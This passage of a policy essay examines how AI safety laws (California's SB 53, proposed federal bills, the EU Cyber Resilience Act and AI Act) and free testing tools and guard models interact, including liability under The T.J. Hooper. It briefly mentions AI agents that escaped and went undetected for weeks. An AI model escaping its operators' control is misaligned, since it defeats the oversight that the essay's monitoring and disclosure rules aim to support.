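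This improves on the promises of 2023, which had no deadline and no one to check compliance. But each company hires its own auditor, and the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. A company that misses the date breaks no law, though it might give a state attorney general another argument that the company was deceptive.

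As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the three proposals for a regulator that could block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

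### Which duties a shared tool can take over

| Duty | What a shared tool can do |
|---|---|
| Run standard tests and record the scores | Perform it |
| Filter what a model takes in and puts out | Perform it |
| List what changed in a revised safety framework | Perform it, if both versions are public |
| Write a safety framework | Support it with templates and test results |
| Report serious incidents | Support it with alerts, logs and ready-made forms |
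| Undergo an audit | Support it with records that an auditor can rerun |
| Disclose something the company would rather hide | Not touch it |
| Give outsiders access | Not touch it |
| Hold back or withdraw a model | Not touch it |
| Pay for harm to others | Not touch it |

For the third row, free software can compare two versions of a framework in a second and mark every edit, and Zhu has published code and a collection of past versions that make this easier. But Zhu could not retrieve three known versions, and found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file under the same address or version label without saying so. A rule requiring companies to keep old versions online would cost almost nothing, and the software could then find the edits.

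Disclosure is different because the obstacle is the company's interest in withholding information. Good monitoring software might have caught the escaping agents weeks before Hugging Face did, and it could have logged all of the alleged 80 incidents. But it would not have made OpenAI send the log to the attorney general. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI answered even a subpoena with only public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

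Wang and colleagues found that only two of 16 companies had a formal channel to the government. An outside evaluator can supply Inspect but needs the company to provide the unreleased model and records of its real use.

Developers sometimes hold a model back voluntarily. Özcan and colleagues note that OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in the summer of 2025, citing safety concerns. OpenAI's framework left the final decision to its chief executive, and the company bore the disadvantages of waiting while its rivals did not. Test scores can inform the release decision, but only a regulator or a court can take it away from the company.

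Liability also requires a court. A tool's logs may be evidence of what a developer knew, but a victim needs a legal claim to use them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California's legislators gave up liability and safety provisions, which the industry had lobbied against, to get SB 53 passed.

### The case against rules

Much of the record so far supports sceptics of AI laws. SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when a type of incident its drafters had not provided for became the biggest AI safety story of the year. The governor's order came in September and the next steps in November, and agencies still have to write the regulations. The maintainer of a free test can add a new scenario within days. This speed helps only those who choose to run the test, but it is still a good reason for legislators to leave technical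 detail out of statutes.

Revenue thresholds leave gaps too. A laboratory with $400 million in revenue is exempt from California's duty to publish a framework and from the fines, however capable its model is. Foreign developers may have little revenue and no American office, and a state attorney general can do little about weights that anybody can download from abroad. Free tools such as Inspect have no threshold, and a Chinese laboratory can use them as easily as a Californian one. The Seoul promises had no revenue threshold either, but the three Chinese companies that signed them published no frameworks.

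Enforcement has been thin. OpenAI's critics identified an alleged breach of SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect, yet when California went to court nine months later, it relied on other laws. A $1 million fine is small for any company large enough to face it. These weaknesses support larger fines and more inspectors as much as they support dropping the rules, but the law will probably achieve little unless the legislature funds inspectors.

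Laws can also lead to box-ticking. If a law punishes a company for breaking its own plan, the company has a reason to keep the plan vague. Zhu's finding that most changes weakened or removed commitments is consistent with that incentive, but competition could produce the same pattern, and many of the revisions predate the law. In an earlier case, some hospitals adopted required security technology only symbolically. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule on deployers alone can make a product less safe than no rule. Setting a minimum content for the plan, as California's regulations might, would address the vagueness but slow updating.

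The hardest objection to answer is that good practice would have spread without binding rules. The largest developers were already running tests and filters when SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack without being required to. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored had reported their models' capabilities. Better and cheaper tools would quite likely lead these firms to test more even without a law.

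Nobody can measure how much law changes developers' behavior, because the same few companies face European law, Californian law, customers and the press all at once, and no comparable group faces none of them. The closest available comparison is between different duties. Without a legal penalty, companies did most where the work was also useful to them, such as describing capabilities, and least where it exposed them to outside scrutiny. Better tools make the useful work easier but do little to change companies' reasons for avoiding scrutiny.

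## Laws that build on shared tools

Legal duties and free tools can also work together, because a law can give firms a reason to use the tools and help maintain them. It can hold sellers responsible for the free software in their products, direct public money to shared software, or let a court treat failure to take a cheap precaution as negligence.

### Sellers who answer for free components

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers nearly all hardware and software on the European market that can connect to a device or a network. A website or cloud service is covered only if it supports such a product. The Act is a product-safety law, like the one behind the CE mark on toys, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027.

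Suppose a company sells a homework app that contains an open source content filter. Under the Act, the company must assess the app's security risks before selling it and exercise due diligence over the filter, even if volunteers wrote the filter and never sold it. The preamble suggests checks such as looking at the filter's update history, searching public databases of known flaws or running extra security tests. The company must handle flaws in the whole app, including the filter, for as long as it supports the app, which normally means at least five years.

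If the company finds a flaw in the filter, it must tell the maintainer, fix its own app and share any fix it has written. If it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the app, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours and file a final report within 14 days of a fix. This reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and also covers products already on sale.

The Act regulates the people behind the filter much more lightly. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open source software intended for commercial use.

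| | Seller of a product | Steward | Volunteer who earns nothing from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Secure the whole product, free components included | Keep a written security policy and help regulators on request | None |
| Reporting starts | September 2026 | December 2027 | Never |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None | None |

The stewards' reporting date comes from the *Frequently Asked Questions* of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* gives a different date, September 2026. According to the guidance, the Linux Foundation's own legal entities will act as stewards and handle the reporting.

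Without the Act, a firm can ship a filter that nobody maintains and leave its customers exposed to the filter's security flaws. From December 2027, the Act will require the firm to repair the filter at its own expense if no one else does.

If 50 sellers ship the same filter and a repair takes 40 hours to write, they would spend 2,000 hours writing it separately, but only 138 if one seller wrote it and the other 49 took two hours each to install it. Every seller would still prefer that somebody else did the work. But waiting will be riskier than before, because the Act forbids putting a product with known exploitable flaws on the market.

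The Act covers weaknesses that attackers can exploit. That probably includes a flaw that lets someone switch the filter off, but not a failure to detect bullying in Hindi. An AI safety law modelled on the Act would have to define what makes a filter defective.

### Has anything flowed back to the projects?

It is too early to see much effect. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey from early 2026, before any of the duties on sellers applied. In that survey, 51 per cent of manufacturers still relied passively on open-source projects for security fixes, and only 32 per cent produced component lists for all their products.

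The Act creates no fund for open source. *The CRA is not about open source* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists four ways a seller can meet the due diligence duty without paying a component's authors: patch a private copy, switch to another component, buy a supported version from a company, or run a scanner and file the output. Nesbitt compares the seller to a haulage firm made responsible for every bridge on its route, which would plan routes with fewer bridges before it started a bridge-repair division. The component list also goes into a private file for regulators, so maintainers can't use it to learn which products include their code.

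Firms also have a financial incentive to contribute repairs to shared projects. The average firm in Lawson's survey spends $258,000 per release cycle on 86 private copies of open source projects, or $3,000 per copy. A firm that can get its repair into the shared version for less than that saves money within one cycle. The Linux Foundation hosts many of the projects that would gain from such contributions, but this calculation doesn't depend on its motives.

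Sellers are more likely to give fixes than money to the open-source projects they use, because the Act requires them to share fixes. But Huehn, in *Upstreaming patches and the Cyber Resilience Act*, thinks it is unclear whether a seller must contribute the fix itself or only information about it, though he leans towards the fix. A seller also needs somebody to send it to, and in Nesbitt's earlier count, 12 per cent of critical repositories were dead.

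Open source projects could get money through Article 25, which lets the European Commission set up voluntary attestations that a project meets some or all of the security requirements. Manufacturers could pay for an attestation and rely on it in their own due diligence. Giacomoni (2026) argues in *ORC's Joint Statement*, published by the Eclipse Foundation, that this could bring projects sustainable long-term funding. Neag, in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*, writes for OpenSSF that some models of self-attestation could undermine the balance that Article 25 aims for. Volunteers could end up doing manufacturers' compliance paperwork unpaid. In July 2026 the scheme still depended on a further act by the Commission.

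Sellers will pass some of the cost on. In Lawson's survey, 47 per cent of small and medium-sized European manufacturers said they expected to raise prices.

### France's purchasing guidelines

Better evidence that a government rule can add to a commons comes from a rule about what the state itself buys. According to ESP Wiki's *Harvard 2019 study on government technology policy effects*, the French prime minister signed Circulaire 5608, a set of guidelines promoting free software in public administration, in September 2012.

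*Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness* (Nagle, 2019) compares France with the rest of the European Union using two methods. Difference-in-differences compares changes over time. If contributions to open source rose from 100 to 160 in France and from 100 to 130 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the policy would be the difference between the two increases, or 30. This assumes that France would otherwise have followed the same path as its neighbours. The synthetic control method makes a closer match by weighting other countries so that their combined trend tracks France's before the policy, then comparing France with that mix afterwards.

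Nagle estimates that the policy led to nearly 600,000 extra contributions a year from France. Paid developers would have charged roughly $20 million a year for the same work, or about $33 per contribution, so most of the contributions must have been small. Nagle also estimates that the policy increased the number of French IT start-ups by 9 to 18 per cent a year.

The result for contributions is more convincing than the one for start-ups, since the guidelines directly concern open source. Many other things affect start-ups, including La French Tech, a separate campaign the French government launched in late 2013 to support them. Both results come from a single country, and a count of contributions does not measure how useful they were.

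The guidelines bound only public bodies, not companies. Taxpayers bore any cost of switching, though the aim was to save them money. A similar rule for AI could favour open filters and test tools in public chatbots. It would probably improve the tools that ministries use, such as filters in the national language. It would do little for tests of whether a model can help build weapons, because most ministries have no use for them.

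### The tugboats without radios

In March 1928 two coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey while the tugs Montrose and T.J. Hooper were towing them from Virginia to New York. Neither tug had a reliable radio, so their crews did not receive the storm warnings. Four other tugs on the route had working radios and avoided the storm, according to Casebriefs, a study site for law students.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable even though it had not broken any settled custom of the trade. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device, and wrote that "Courts must in the end say what is required". Later courts have applied the principle elsewhere. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* lists a 1974 Washington state case in which the court found doctors negligent for omitting a routine eye-pressure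 test for glaucoma, although the profession did not require the test for patients under 40.

Hand later put the idea as a formula. A party is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*. In the earlier example, a firm has a 0.2 chance of causing a loss of 100, so *PL* is 20. If the only filter on the market costs the firm 30 a year, leaving it out is not careless. If someone publishes a free filter that costs 9 to fit and run, leaving it out becomes careless. A free tool can therefore tighten what the law requires without any new legislation.

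The threat of damages also gives the firm a reason to spend more on the filter. A firm that bore only 40 per cent of the loss had reason to spend at most 8, but one that expects to pay for all of it has reason to spend up to 20.

Under the formula, a business is more easily excused for skipping a precaution when the danger is small. The shop in the worked example would spend about $9,300 in the first year on a free guard model. If its chatbot were expected to cause $2,000 of harm a year, a court applying the formula would excuse the shop for not using the model. A chatbot that advises on medicine doses might cause $50,000 of harm, and its owner would have a much weaker excuse.

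Applying *The T.J. Hooper* to guard models is still an argument by analogy. The case shows that a court will look past industry custom, but not that tug owners then bought radios. Victims would still have trouble proving what caused the harm, though a free filter might make this easier, since an expert can run it on the logged conversation to see whether it would have blocked the reply. If the filter misses four in ten dangerous requests, the defendant would have a reasonable defense.

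### Protection for firms that follow a framework

Liability of this kind leaves firms guessing what a court will expect. Some laws offer a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a firm that follows a recognised standard. Ohio's 2018 data protection law gives a business a defence against certain data breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including red teaming. PyRIT or garak, which are free, could do some of that testing and so help a firm qualify for the protection.

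Under the CRA too, if a product meets an official European standard, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Makers of some sensitive products can then assess their products themselves instead of paying an outside assessor. Makers of open source products in the sensitive categories can also self-assess if they publish the technical documentation.

In all these cases, the firm pays for compliance, and victims bear the losses if the standard proves too weak. There is little direct evidence that safe harbours improve security. They let a small firm learn in advance what is enough, as immature hospitals did from their checklists, but they give a firm inside the harbour little reason to do more. They also limit a court's power, under Hand's principle, to find a whole industry's practice inadequate.

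Who writes the standard therefore matters. Only 16 per cent of the manufacturers in Lawson's survey were actively helping to develop the CRA's standards, and 46 per cent were unaware of the standards or unsure whether they were involved. The largest AI developers have the staff to attend standards meetings, and if they dominate the process, the resulting standard could protect them from claims that their testing was inadequate.

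### Open source exemptions in the AI Act

The AI Act also puts duties on sellers but exempts AI systems released under free and open source licences, unless they are high-risk, banned by the Act or subject to transparency duties such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

A company that sells a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, must have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and help they will provide. A separate exemption means that suppliers who publish tools and components under a free and open source licence don't have to sign one. Code such as Inspect or garak clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether guard models do, because the exemption excludes general-purpose AI models and many guard models were built from one.

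Developers of open-weight general-purpose models don't have to write the technical documentation that other developers must give regulators and customers, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

The seller of the finished system bears the burden of all this, since it has to meet the full requirements without a right to the component maker's help. That is sensible when the maker is a volunteer, but the exemption applies equally to Microsoft and a student. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule that binds only the downstream firm can lead the upstream firm to do less on safety. The exemption's effect is hard to measure because nobody records the tools that people decided not to publish.

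### Governments that build the tool themselves

A government can build a tool without requiring anyone to use it, as with Inspect. The EU, by contrast, is paying for tools that help firms meet their duties under the CRA. It has funded a project, coordinated by the Eclipse Foundation, to make free software for small firms, including programs that list a product's components and prepare its compliance documents. Taxpayers therefore cover some of the fixed cost of compliance, which is hardest on small sellers.

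ENISA also runs the platform through which companies must report exploited flaws. The platform's tender had a maximum budget of €11 million over four years, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* (2026). Six days before reporting became mandatory, the platform had no published address. It opened on time, but companies must fill in a form by hand for each report because software can't submit one. In the launch version, a counter could show a report as overdue before the legal 72 hours had passed. ENISA tells companies to wait if the platform is down, so an outage delays every company's report.

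Outsiders can't yet judge whether the reports help, because the reports aren't in a public register and ENISA's first report on trends is due by September 2028.

### Duties that frighten off volunteers

An early draft of the CRA would have done more harm to open source than the final text. GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability* (2023) warned that the draft would regulate any project in which a company's employee had the right to change the code. Projects might then have banned maintainers who worked for companies, and companies might have banned their staff from contributing. Such bans would have cut off one of the main ways firms pay for upkeep.

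ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act* reports that legislators eased the Act's terms for open source in a deal on 30 November 2023. Under the final text, financial support from manufacturers does not in itself make a project commercial, and people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for are exempt. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's description of the Commission's guidance, donations usually don't bring a project under the Act either, unless people have to donate to get the software or its updates.

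Developers have remained worried since the draft became law. In Lawson's survey, 61 per cent of the 109 non-commercial developers were unsure of their status under the Act, and 59 per cent said that clear guidance would reassure them about continuing to contribute. The survey doesn't show that any developers have stopped contributing. The Act was also meant to exempt stewards from fines, but by mistake the first published text exempted them only from the lower tiers and not the highest. The EU corrected this only in July 2025.

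An AI law that made the publisher of a free guard model liable for every harmful message the model missed would have a similar effect, and might deter companies as well as volunteers. The CRA's distinction between sellers and publishers is the obvious precedent for avoiding this.

### Frozen practice and the American retreat

A law that named one version of an attack tester could also hold safety practice back, because developers already train their models to resist published attacks and would soon pass the test easily. The CRA avoids this by setting requirements and leaving most detail to standards that experts can revise. CISA's repair orders instead impose a constant duty to fix the flaws on a list that the agency updates. An AI law could likewise require developers to run a current set of tests, and let a public institute change the set and keep some of the tests secret.

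The United States tried a lighter requirement for software security and then dropped it. Two Biden administration memoranda required federal agencies to get a signed form from software producers, attesting that they followed secure development practices, before using certain products. The government put the process in place across agencies in 2024. The White House budget office withdrew both memoranda on 23 January 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

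The new memorandum called the old requirements "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). Agencies may still use the form, but each now decides what assurance to ask for. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) expects more uncertainty for software sellers, who used to fill in one form and may now face many.

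"Unproven" is a fair description, since the form recorded a promise without measuring anything and the process had existed government-wide for less than two years. "Burdensome" is more doubtful. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner writes for the industry body SAFECode, whose members had good reason to complain about paperwork. They did not find the form especially burdensome, and mainly objected that it covered only a subset of the practices in the government's framework.

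Five months later, the same administration issued BOD 26-04, CISA's latest order on repairs, so it had not retreated from every security mandate. A scan can check a repair, but the form required agencies to take the seller's word.
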